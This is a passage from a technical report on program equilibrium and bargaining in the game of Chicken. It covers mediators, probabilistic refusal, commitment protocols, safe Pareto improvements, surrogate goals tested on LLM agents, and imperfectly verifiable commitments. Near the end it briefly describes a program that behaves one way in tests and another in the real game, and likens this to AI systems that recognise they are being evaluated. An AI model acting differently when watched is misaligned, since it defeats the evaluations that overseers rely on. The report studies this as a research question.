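In the randomising equilibrium, each player goes straight a third of the time and averages 4⅔. If a public coin toss decides who goes straight, each averages slightly less, 4.5. A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately telling each player only its own move. Each player then averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

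A player who hears "go straight" knows that the other will swerve, so obeying gives 7 rather than 6. A player who hears "swerve" knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving then gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and going straight gives (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each player's instruction must stay secret from the other, because if both were told to swerve and one found out, that player would go straight to get 7.

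With the payoffs used in this report, the private signal adds nothing, because a public coin toss already gives each player 2, the most they can both get. For programs, the coin could be a shared sequence of random numbers, which Cooper and colleagues give to every program as an input. The programs still have to interpret it the same way. If one takes heads to mean that player 1 goes straight and the other takes it to mean that player 2 does, they either both go straight or both swerve. They then crash half the time and average 1 each, which is less than they would get by ignoring the coin and randomising separately.

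Aumann also showed that players can be in a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. If they start from the same prior beliefs, differ only in what they have learned since, and each always choose the move with the highest expected payoff given what they know, their moves form a correlated equilibrium. In our table, a player goes straight only if it thinks the other is at least as likely to swerve as to go straight. A crash therefore can't be more likely than either outcome in which only one player goes straight, so its probability is at most 1/3. If two players are each confident that the other will yield, and they crash nearly every time, they can't have started from the same prior.

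When the signal has to be private, the players need a mediator they both trust or a substitute for one. With talk alone, two players who have unlimited computing power can't do better than a coin toss over the ordinary equilibria. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, got around this by assuming that the players have too little computing power to break each other's encryption. In their version of Chicken, each player's expected payoff is 3 with a coin toss and 3⅓ with the private signal.

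Their method lets two players draw a pair of moves from a list so that each learns only its own move. In outline, it works like this:

1. Player 1 shuffles the three crash-free pairs of moves, encrypts every move separately, and sends the list to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks a pair at random. It disguises player 1's encrypted move so that player 1 can't tell which pair it came from, and adds a secret random number to its own encrypted move. The encryption scheme allows both steps without decrypting anything.
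3. Player 1 decrypts the two results. The first is its own move. The second looks random, and player 1 sends it back.
4. Player 2 subtracts its secret number and learns its own move.

As they go, the players prove to each other that they have followed the steps, without revealing anything else. But cryptography can't make a player obey the result. Dodis and colleagues point out that even a player caught cheating can still choose whatever move is best for it, so the other player needs to threaten a punishment, such as going straight in Chicken. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, proved that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without relying on empty threats. Programs have an advantage over people here, because a threat isn't empty if it's written into code that the opponent can read.

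### Refusing some of the time

All these rules require the other program to take part, and NerveBot doesn't. If programs always yield to NerveBot, designers have a reason to submit NerveBot, but a program that never yields will crash every time it meets one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer to unfair demands is to accept them only some of the time. In one of his stories, children divide 12 chips, and a fair share is 6. One child proposes a split, and if the other refuses it, neither gets anything. A child who is offered 5 chips accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer, who asked for 7, then gets slightly less than 6 on average and would have done better to offer an even split. A child who is offered 4 accepts with a probability somewhat further below 6/8, so a proposer who asks for 8 gets even less on average.

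In Chicken, if a program goes straight with probability r against a verified NerveBot, NerveBot's designer gets 3(1 − r) on average, which is less than 2 once r exceeds 1/3. The refusing program gets 1 − r on average, compared with the 1 it would get by always swerving. At r = 1/3, refusal lowers the designer's payoff from 3 to 2 and the refuser's from 1 to about 0.67, a loss one third as large.

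The exchange is less favourable when a crash is worse. One write-up of the idea uses a version of Chicken where each player loses 100 in a crash, gains 5 by going straight alone, and loses 1 by yielding alone. A fair coin toss over who yields gives each player an average of 2. Refusing to yield about 3% of the time lowers the committed player's average from 5 to 2, but it also lowers the refuser's from −1 to about −3.8. The refuser crashes less often than in our table, but loses about 2.8 points to take 3 from the player it is trying to deter.

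Once the other designer has submitted NerveBot, refusing can only lose points in that game. The policy gains points when designers see it in advance and submit something more cooperative as a result. Suppose every opponent would go straight against a program known to yield. If they expected refusal, a fraction f of them would agree to a fair lottery, and the rest would submit NerveBot anyway. Refusing then averages about 2f + 0.67(1 − f) points, while yielding averages 1, so refusing is better when f is above 1/4.

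The same write-up recommends treating a stone with a threat painted on it like any other threat, even though a stone can't be deterred. If a program yielded to every opponent that plainly ignored its policy, designers would submit such opponents. Refusing to yield makes sense when somebody chose to send the stone, but it only causes a loss when the obstacle is one that nobody sent.

The random choice also has to be unpredictable. If the opponent can predict when the program will refuse, it can swerve in just those games and get 3(1 − r) + r, or 3 − 2r, on average, which is still about 2.33 when r is 1/3. The program would have to refuse half the time to bring this down to 2, and the two would then in effect be playing a fair lottery.

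The two sides need to know each other's payoffs, but they don't need to agree on what is fair. If player 1 doesn't know what player 2 gains by going straight, it can't work out how often to refuse. The write-up recommends never giving in when the other side's payoffs are completely unknown.

Different ideas of fairness still lead to crashes. Suppose player 1 thinks a payoff of 2 each is fair. Player 2 honestly believes it deserves more, and insists on a lottery over who yields that gives it d on average and player 1 4 − d. If player 1 refuses, both go straight and crash. Player 1 accepts with a probability of about 2/d, so that player 2 doesn't gain by its demand.

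| Player 2 insists on | Chance of a crash | Player 1's average if it always accepts | Player 1's average with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 5% | 1.9 | 1.81 |
| 2.25 | 11% | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 33% | 1 | 0.67 |

Small disagreements rarely cause a crash, so programs with similar standards can usually cooperate. In Yudkowsky's story, a child who isn't sure what is fair sometimes offers an extra chip to avoid a refusal. Replacing the crash with a milder outcome would make the remaining refusals less harmful.

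Refusal is a commitment, because the program keeps to its rule even when swerving would give it a better outcome. But refusal gives nobody a reason to hurry, and a program that refuses is safer to meet than NerveBot. Two NerveBots always crash, but two programs that refuse in this way never do if they agree on what is fair.

The other side can still defend its own standard in the same way. Probabilistic refusal makes the resulting clashes rarer, but it doesn't settle whose standard should prevail.

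### Time to take a commitment back

Some clashes happen only because messages take time to arrive, so two players can each commit before hearing from the other, like Schelling's bargainers who write to each other. *Boomerang protocol to dissolve some commitment races* proposes a delay during which the players can undo their commitments. The name refers to a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

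The players make their commitments through a shared system, such as the Ethereum network or an international body. The system records when each player published a commitment and enforces these rules:

1. Every commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, and nobody can shorten it. Otherwise the players would race to end the period first.
2. Before the period ends, each player decides whether to keep or revoke the commitment and submits that decision in sealed form, as a hash. The player reveals it only afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, which discourages players from showing their decisions to the other side.
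3. A player may make the decision depend on another player's decision only if the other's tentative period ends first.

In the post's example, each driver gets −100 in a crash, 10 for going straight while the other swerves, and −20 for swerving while the other goes straight. The tentative period lasts one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game. Bob hasn't heard about this and makes the same commitment a second later. Before his minute is up, Bob submits a sealed decision to revoke his commitment if Alice keeps hers. Alice submits a sealed decision to keep hers. When both have revealed their decisions, Alice's commitment becomes binding and Bob's lapses, so he swerves.

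Bob has a good reason to choose the conditional decision, because it never does worse than going straight regardless. If Alice revokes her commitment, he keeps his and gets 10, and if she keeps hers, he loses 20 rather than 100. He also can't frighten Alice by threatening to go straight, because she decides without seeing his choice. Alice can expect Bob to make the conditional decision, so she keeps her commitment.

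A fourth rule allows bargaining. A later player may let an earlier one make its decision depend on the later player's new commitment, and the earlier player may decline. In a second version of the example, Bob proposes that both drivers stop and offers to publicly declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1. Alice would get 11 instead of 10, and Bob would lose 1 instead of 20. Alice revokes her original commitment on condition that Bob keeps his new one.

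A commenter objected that the delay doesn't change anything essential, because Bob could always have chosen not to commit. The commenter saw no difference if the protocol keeps the order of commitments, and argued that if it changes the order, the first player will prefer a commitment that can't be revoked. Someone replied that Bob committed only because he hadn't yet heard about Alice. The protocol lets him withdraw once he knows his commitment is pointless, and Alice loses nothing because hers becomes final first.

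The reply is right about crashes caused by delayed news, but the objection is right about who wins, since Alice gets her way because she was a second faster. The protocol is meant to leave a single race at the very beginning, but players still have a reason to enter it before they have thought about what they are committing to. The protocol also makes the outcome depend on timing in a game that logical order would otherwise decide. If designers submit two programs at the same moment, neither commitment comes first, so the system would need some other way to rank them.

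If both sides accept a common system, it could decide who yields by a coin toss instead of favoring the faster side. The coin toss works when both sides know in advance that they are playing Chicken. The tentative period also helps when they don't know this, because it gives them time to discover that two commitments are incompatible.

The proposal calls getting everyone to accept the system its biggest challenge, since the rules do nothing about commitments that players make elsewhere. It also describes a way to cheat within the system, in which a player publicly announces a decision and pays a trusted go-between to seal and submit it. The player can't reveal the sealed decision early, but if the go-between is known to be reliable, the other side will believe the announcement. Alice and Bob would then each have a reason, once again, to be the first to announce that they will go straight.

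## Making a clash of commitments less costly

Two designers who can't agree on whose program should yield may still agree on what should happen when neither does. Both get 0 from a crash, so both would gain from replacing it with a milder outcome. The hard part is doing this without giving the programs a reason to go straight more often.

### The same dispute without the war

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. A commission can demand the desert or give it up, and it can raise an army or not. An unarmed country risks invasion, so raising an army is better whatever the other country does. If both commissions raise armies and demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

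The two parliaments don't know how their commissions would settle the dispute, but they can change the instructions. They tell the commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as exactly as bad as a war. The commissions now face the same problem as before, with unarmed demands in place of armed ones, so each should demand the desert whenever it would have demanded it with an army. If both demand it, nobody gets hurt. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, since a country could otherwise profit by sending an army against an unarmed neighbour.

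A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. This one is *safe* because that holds however the commissions would have played the original game. The parliaments therefore don't have to estimate the chance of war or solve the equilibrium selection problem. They need only two assumptions about their commissions:

- A commission never uses a move that is worse than some other move whatever the opponent does, and removing such moves doesn't change how it plays.
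- Commissions play isomorphic games alike. Two games are isomorphic if we can turn one into the other by renaming the moves, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) addresses the more general problem of choosing which game a group of agents will play without knowing which equilibrium they would reach.

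### Softening the crash in Chicken

Chicken has no unused pair of moves like the unarmed ones, so the designers have to add a milder outcome. Suppose they agree that if both programs choose to go straight, both cars will swerve instead and each designer will destroy something worth 1. Each designer then gets 1 instead of 0.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
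| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |

The programs must still choose as if the payoff in the bottom right cell were 0. If each would have gone straight half the time, they clash in 25% of games, and each designer's average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.75. If they would never have clashed, the average payoffs stay the same.

The programs might, however, respond to the new payoffs. If the other program swerves, a program gets 3 by going straight and 2 by swerving. If the other goes straight, it now gets 1 either way. Going straight is therefore never worse than swerving, so both programs may always go straight. Each designer then gets 1 in every game, which is less than the 1.5 they would get on average if the programs randomised and crashes were real.

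The same problem arises if the agreement only sometimes takes effect. Let s be the chance that a clash ends in the milder outcome, and q the chance that the other program goes straight. Going straight yields 3(1 − q) + sq on average, and swerving yields 2 − q. These averages are equal when q = 1/(2 − s), which gives the randomising equilibrium for each s.

| Chance s of the milder outcome | Each goes straight | Real crashes | Average payoff | Average if each still went straight half the time |
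|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 22% | 1.33 | 1.625 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 8% | 1.09 | 1.725 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1.75 |

Real crashes become rarer, but the players clash so much more often that they end up worse off. Insurers call this effect moral hazard, where people take more risks when someone else covers the damage.

In the desert example, the commissions don't respond to the milder outcome because they are instructed (or paid) as if it were a war. But the people who choose the commissions could still respond to it by choosing ones that demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, describes two conditions that would rule out such inflated demands. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same whether or not its counterpart takes part in the scheme. Under foreknowledge independence,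 it demands what it would have if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

In Chicken, a program that goes straight only against opponents that soften crashes violates participation independence. An opponent can see this in the code and refuse to soften the crash. Suppose instead that a designer submits a NerveBot that accepts the milder outcome. It goes straight against everyone, so it satisfies participation independence. But if the designer would have submitted SwerveBot against an opponent that never softens crashes, that choice violates foreknowledge independence. The code doesn't show what the designer would otherwise have done. The Center considers it an open question whether agents need to satisfy foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition.

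### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players assign no probabilities to how their representatives will play. Designers who do assign such probabilities might turn down a safe improvement, for instance because they fear losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask when designers who maximise their expected payoff would adopt one.

They build the improvement into the programs. Each designer starts with an ordinary program, the default, and wraps it in a procedure for renegotiating:

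1. Check whether the opponent's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default against it.
2. If it does, work out how the two defaults would play each other.
3. Look up that outcome in both programs' renegotiation functions. Such a function replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players.
4. If both functions return the same outcome, play this program's part in it. If they don't, play the default's move.

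In Chicken, both functions could turn a crash into (1, 1) and leave every other outcome unchanged. Two countries about to go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

In step 2, each default reads only the other default, not the procedure around it. So a default can't bargain harder in response to renegotiation by its opponent, and the programs satisfy participation independence.

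Suppose a designer has chosen the program with the highest expected payoff. Wrapping it in this procedure doesn't change the result against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate, or one whose function returns a different outcome. If both functions return the same outcome, the designer gets at least as much as before. The wrapped program's expected payoff is therefore never lower than the original's, whatever probabilities the designer assigns to the possible opponents. This is true even if the designer chose NerveBot because they wrongly expected the other side to yield.

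This argument assumes that opponents don't punish renegotiation. When no renegotiation takes place, they must treat the wrapped program exactly as they would treat its default. A program that swerved against plain NerveBot but went straight against a wrapped one would break this rule. If it didn't renegotiate itself, it would also get 0 instead of 1 by going straight. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible. The Center on Long-Term Risk is less sure, because agents might set their demands by a coarse feature such as whether the counterpart uses safe improvements at all. Since wrapping a program may bring no expected gain, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that indifferent designers choose to renegotiate.

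The procedure works only if both functions return the same outcome. Player 1 would like to replace a crash with (3, 1), and player 2 with (1, 3). If both insist, they crash as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

### A minimum for each player

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. A program can choose its set based on the other program's code. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both players. If the sets don't overlap, the programs play their defaults.

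With such sets, each player can secure its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are those without a crash, so each player can secure a payoff of at least 1.

To see why, suppose the programs would otherwise crash. Player 1 adds to its set every outcome in which player 2 gets exactly 1 and player 1 gets between 1 and 3. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. The two additions overlap only at (1, 1), so the programs reach at least that. (They don't need to destroy anything to get there. An even lottery between both swerving and crashing also pays each player 1 on average.)

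Adding these outcomes doesn't weaken player 1's bargaining position. Suppose player 1 hopes that player 2 will accept (3, 1). Player 2 gets 1 there and in every outcome player 1 has added, so it gains nothing by withdrawing (3, 1). If player 1 had also offered (2, 2), player 2 could withdraw (3, 1) and get 2. A player may therefore be unwilling to offer the other player more than the minimum.

The sets have to depend on the other program, because an extra offer can lower a player's own payoff. Suppose an unusually timid player 2 would accept either (2, 0.8) or (1, 1) instead of a crash. If player 1's set includes only (2, 0.8), player 1 gets 2. If player 1 also always offers (1, 1), the selection rule may pick that, and player 1 gets only 1. A program that reads player 2's code can add (1, 1) only when it helps.

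The proof again assumes that nobody punishes renegotiation. It also assumes that when a player adds these outcomes, the opponent reacts only by adding some of the same ones to its own set. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues wrote the paper, now says the procedure needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which encourages opponents to exploit it. In Chicken, a designer who can count on getting (1, 1) after any clash has no reason to swerve, as in the last row of the table above. The Center would offer the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder against those who offer it.

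SwerveBot is also guaranteed a minimum of 1, whatever program it faces, but it gives up any chance of 3. A renegotiating program keeps that chance, and if its attempt to get 3 fails, it does no worse than if it had yielded from the start.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum. Suppose player 1 is confident that player 2 will eventually settle for 1.01, leaving 2.99 for player 1. Player 1's best plan is then to offer only 1.01. If player 2 is equally confident that player 1 will settle for 1.01, each ends up with at most 1.01. Extra rounds don't help, even if the programs must improve the outcome for both players in every round, because each improvement can be tiny. In Chicken, two designers could therefore stay close to (1, 1) when (2, 2) was available.

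The designers still have to agree on the selection rule, much as they would have to agree on a programming language. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this gives the designers nothing to bargain over, because a player can get the same result under a different rule by changing its set. The programs also have to recognise each other as renegotiating programs. The theory assumes that both designers know the payoffs and submit their programs independently.

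### Giving an agent something else to protect

Renegotiation requires both sides to take part. With a surrogate goal, the side that expects threats can do most of the work alone.

Suppose a business owner lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the business leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival loses $100 and the business suffers. So the owner gives the agent an extra goal that makes it care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on negative advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses this threat and the rival carries it out, the owner loses nothing.

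The rival is no worse off, though it would be if the agent never gave in to threats. The owner also doesn't have to work out how strong the rival's position is, which he would need to do if he offered the rival money to leave him alone.

Because the two threats are equally effective, the rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The owner could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertising threat, but this could hurt the owner if the rival doesn't understand the arrangement and makes that threat anyway. The rival also has to believe that the agent really minds money being burned.

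The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that a surrogate goal may work only if the owner adopts it before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has the goal has no reason to inflate its demands, because it would count burned money as a loss. But if the owner sets the demands himself, he has a reason to inflate them, because he knows that burned money will never hurt him.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models this goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether the model responded to both in the same way. They compared four methods:

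- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, in which they trained the model to answer each money-burning threat as it had answered the matching ordinary threat
- three separate prompts, which detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation
- the same three steps, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation

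The three steps run in separate conversations so that the model doesn't see the original threat when it decides. Otherwise it might refuse more often because burning money harms nobody. If the detection and translation are perfect, the model responds exactly as it would to an ordinary threat.

Fine-tuning and one of the three-step methods worked about equally well, and both did far better than the simple prompt. Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects, using pointless threats, situations where someone might burn money without threatening anybody, and standard tests of ability and behaviour. The three-step approach had the fewest side effects. Fine-tuning and the simple prompt had strong unwanted effects in some tests with some models.

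These results show that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike when its only choices are to give in or refuse, but not that a rival would switch to the harmless threat. All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by 2026.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

A company or a government can't easily prove that it minds a substitute outcome as much as a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for safe improvements that rely only on promises about behaviour. Others can check such a promise against what the players did, so courts or a player's reputation can enforce it.

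One kind of promise is to give up certain moves. Another uses a "token game", in which the players write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. These moves matter only because the players have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real outcomes for each combination of moves.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld use the example of two countries that dispute part of a newly ice-free sea passage. Each can claim the disputed part or the whole passage, either by announcement or by sending its navy. Whichever method a country uses, it always does better by claiming only the disputed part, so neither would normally claim the whole passage. The remaining options form a game of Chicken over the disputed part. But if both countries claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, they get 8 and −1. Their total of 7 is higher than the total for any outcome of the Chicken game, and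 the countries can use this outcome to improve the token game.

| What the countries write | Original payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

For example, a lottery with a two-thirds chance of (8, −1) and a one-third chance of (−1, 8) gives average payoffs of 5 and 2. Every token payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the games are isomorphic, and the countries should play them alike. (The paper gives −5.5 for the clash between navies, which doesn't fit its own formula. The correct −4 is achievable with an even lottery between joint control and war.)

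Token games can't improve ordinary Chicken. The players respond to their true payoffs, so for the new game to be isomorphic to the old one, each player's new payoffs must equal the old ones times a constant, plus another constant. The outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 3) are already efficient, so no safe improvement can change them. Since each player's 3 must stay 3 and each 1 must stay 1, the multiplier is 1, the added constant is 0, and the crash payoff stays at 0. Raising only the crash payoff would break the isomorphism, which is how going straight became so attractive earlier.

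Chicken has a safe improvement if both players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default and promise to act on the result. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when players can do this, a safe improvement exists whenever they could end up in an inefficient outcome. Programs can reveal their defaults through their code, as DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs do.

### Selling the risk of a crash

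*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or trade with outsiders. Payments help in an uneven game of Chicken where going straight alone is worth 6 to player 1 and 5 to player 2, but they improve only player 1's payoffs. Payments don't help with the payoffs used in this report, because the two players' payoffs already add up to 4 in every outcome without a crash.

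Trading with an outsider does help. The players agree that both cars will swerve whatever the tokens show, and that they will settle the difference in money. If one player writes "straight" and the other "swerve", the one who wrote "swerve" pays the other 1, which gives payoffs of 3 and 1. If both write "straight", each pays 2 to the holder of a ticket, leaving both players with 0. The players sell this ticket to the outsider before they write their moves.

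The ticket pays 4 after a clash and nothing otherwise. A buyer who expects clashes in 25% of games would pay up to 1 for it. If the players split that price, each gains 0.5 in every game, so their average payoff in the randomising equilibrium rises from 1.5 to 2. The gain is the same whatever the outcome, so their incentives don't change and a clash is still the worst outcome.

The players must not make other commitments before the sale, because those commitments could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer must not be able to influence the game, and the players must not treat the price as a clue to each other's plans. An escrow service could hold the money and keep the price hidden until both players have moved. The buyer is making a bet and may lose.

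Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how often safe improvements exist. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 moves, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the table, "assigned payoffs" means Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, where representatives play for payoffs that differ from the players' own.

| Method | A safe improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Both can gain, but prefer different improvements |
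|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Assigned payoffs | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Assigned payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Token game, destroying payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments make token games about five times as likely to offer an improvement, but in 71% of those cases only one player can gain. They also make the players more likely to want different improvements, which brings back the selection problem. If the players also rule out moves that are always worse than some mixture of other moves, the 46.3% rises to 51.6%.

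The percentages depend heavily on how Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated the games. Random payoffs don't resemble those of a typical conflict, and improvements are harder to find in larger games because a move is less likely to be always worse than another. The experiment also leaves out games in which each player has only two moves, such as Chicken.

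## When commitments cannot be fully verified

A designer can commit by submitting NerveBot, but this works only if the opponent can tell that the program is NerveBot. So far, we have assumed that each program reads the other's actual code. In practice, the copy the opponent reads may contain errors, the designer may show one program and run another, or the opponent may see only how the program behaved in tests.

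### A first move seen through noise

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995) separated these assumptions in *Commitment and observability in games* and found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) use a two-firm market that closely follows Bagwell's example. The leader expands its output or holds it steady, and the follower then cuts back or holds steady. The leader's payoff is listed first.

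| | Follower cuts back | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower with perfect sight cuts back when the leader expands and holds when the leader holds. The leader therefore expands and gets 4.80.

Now suppose the follower gets a wrong report 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader expands, it treats any report that the leader held as an error and cuts back regardless. But then the leader does better by holding, which pays 6.40, so the leader can't expand for certain in any equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is for both firms to hold, which gives the leader 3.20, just as if neither firm could see the other's choice.

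Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. With 1% noise, this market has an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower cuts back after every report of expansion and after about 49% of reports that the leader did not expand. The leader's average payoff is 4.78, almost as much as with perfect visibility, and the difference disappears as the noise shrinks.

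Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found a similar result for larger groups in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. Except for special payoffs, at least one outcome that involves no empty threats when commitments are perfectly visible is also the limit of equilibrium outcomes as the noise shrinks toward zero.

Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on 120 students, with 20 leaders at each noise level. The students played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

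| Wrong reports | Leaders who expanded in round 1 | Leaders who expanded in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10% noise, Bagwell's prediction looked right at first, but more leaders expanded as they gained experience. With 1% noise, nearly all leaders were expanding by the end. (Huck and Müller suspect that the students who played without noise varied their moves out of boredom.) The results favour van Damme and Hurkens.

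### The noisy leader in Chicken

In the market, the leader's advantage is fragile because a leader who expects the follower to cut back would rather hold. In Chicken, going straight is already the best reply to a swerve. So however noisy the reports are, it is still an equilibrium for player 1 to go straight and player 2 to swerve regardless of the report.

But the opposite outcome is now an equilibrium too. If player 2 is certain that player 1 will swerve, player 2 treats any report of "straight" as an error and goes straight, so player 1 does best to swerve. With perfect sight, this outcome would rest on an empty threat, because player 2 would have to go straight even after seeing player 1 do the same. With noise, player 2 only has to believe that the report is wrong. Moving first therefore no longer guarantees player 1 a payoff of 3, and may leave player 1 with 1.

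Randomising doesn't restore the leader's advantage here as it does in the market. With 1% noise, in the only other equilibrium, player 1 goes straight in 1% of games, and player 2 goes straight after every report of a swerve and after about two-thirds of reports of "straight". Player 1's average payoff is barely more than 1.

If reports of player 1's move are wrong with probability ε, player 2 should swerve after a report of "straight" whenever it had given that move a probability above ε beforehand. With 1% noise, player 2 would have to have been more than 99% sure that player 1 would swerve to go straight after such a report. Small accidental errors should therefore rarely deprive a first mover of the advantage.

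Forgery is more damaging because the errors all favour one side. A designer whose program swerves wants the opponent to read NerveBot's code instead. If every such designer could forge the code, player 2 would receive NerveBot's code from everybody and learn nothing from it.

Doubts about visibility can also help the first mover. Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2018), in *Rationalizability and Observability*, study players who are unsure what their opponents believe about who can see what. Their example is a game in which two people want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and the argument also applies to Chicken. Suppose player 1 moves first and both players know that player 2 can't see the move, but player 2 thinks player 1 takes it for granted that the move is visible. Player 2 then expects player 1 to go straight, and swerves. If player 1 knows what player 2 thinks, player 1 goes straight.

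We can add more layers of belief about belief without changing the moves. Player 1 wins as long as the doubt exists at some layer and nobody suspects that player 1 might see player 2's move. The timing of the moves can then decide the game even though neither player sees the other's move.

Penta and Zuazo-Garin connect this to experiments where the first mover tends to get their preferred outcome even when the other player can't see their move. They quote the economist David Kreps, who found that this happened over 70% of the time when he played such a coordination game with Stanford students. They claim only that the theory predicts what people do, not that people reason through all these layers.

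### Changing a program without changing how it looks

A leader's commitment requires only one player to see the other, but mutual swerving requires each program to detect whether the other would go straight.

Duclaux and colleagues model programs that have only partial information about each other. Each program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each, instead of the opponent's code. The list depends on the opponent's actual program, but several programs may produce the same list. The programs can in effect read each other's code if every program produces a different list, and they get no information about each other if all programs produce the same one.

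A player has *undetectable deviations* if they can always change their program's move without changing what the other program receives. More exactly, for any program the player might submit, any list it might receive about the opponent, and either move, there must be a program that looks the same to the opponent as the original and makes that move when it receives that list.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and the designers don't randomise, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium. Player 1's designer could switch to a look-alike that makes the best reply to player 2's move. Player 2's program would receive the same list and make the same move, so player 1 would get the best-reply payoff. Switching can't raise player 1's payoff in equilibrium, so the original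 program must already get that much. The same is true of player 2, so each move is a best reply to the other. Conversely, two programs that always make the moves of a pure equilibrium of the ordinary game are in equilibrium whatever they can see.

In Chicken, this rules out mutual swerving, with payoffs (2, 2), because either designer could switch to a look-alike program that goes straight and get 3. The two outcomes in which one program swerves and the other goes straight, (3, 1) and (1, 3), remain. CliqueBot and FairBot can sustain mutual swerving only because they can detect such a switch.

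The condition requires each list to fit at least two programs, one for each move, so eight programs can produce at most four different lists. Programs that read each other's exact code never meet this condition.

Suppose player 2 sees only how player 1's program moved on a set of test inputs. Player 1's designer can then submit a program that swerves in every test and goes straight in the real game. Tests prevent this only if the program can't distinguish them from the real game. Duclaux and colleagues note that people who test AI systems face the same problem when a system recognises that it is being evaluated. Cooper and colleagues' simulating programs avoid this problem because a simulated program's input doesn't show that the program is being simulated.

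Designers who randomise can do better than the theorem suggests, even if the opponent can see only a program's label, 0 or 1. They can run the same lottery that CliqueBots can by choosing their labels at random. Player 1 goes straight if the labels match, and player 2 goes straight if they differ.

Either designer would lose by secretly changing what their program does. Swerving when it is their turn to go straight gives them 2 instead of 3, and going straight when it is their turn to swerve causes a crash. So as long as the designers share the convention, they average 2 each and never crash, even though neither can verify the other's rule. The lottery works because each of its results is an equilibrium of ordinary Chicken. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the only ordinary equilibrium is mutual defection, so such a lottery wouldn't help.

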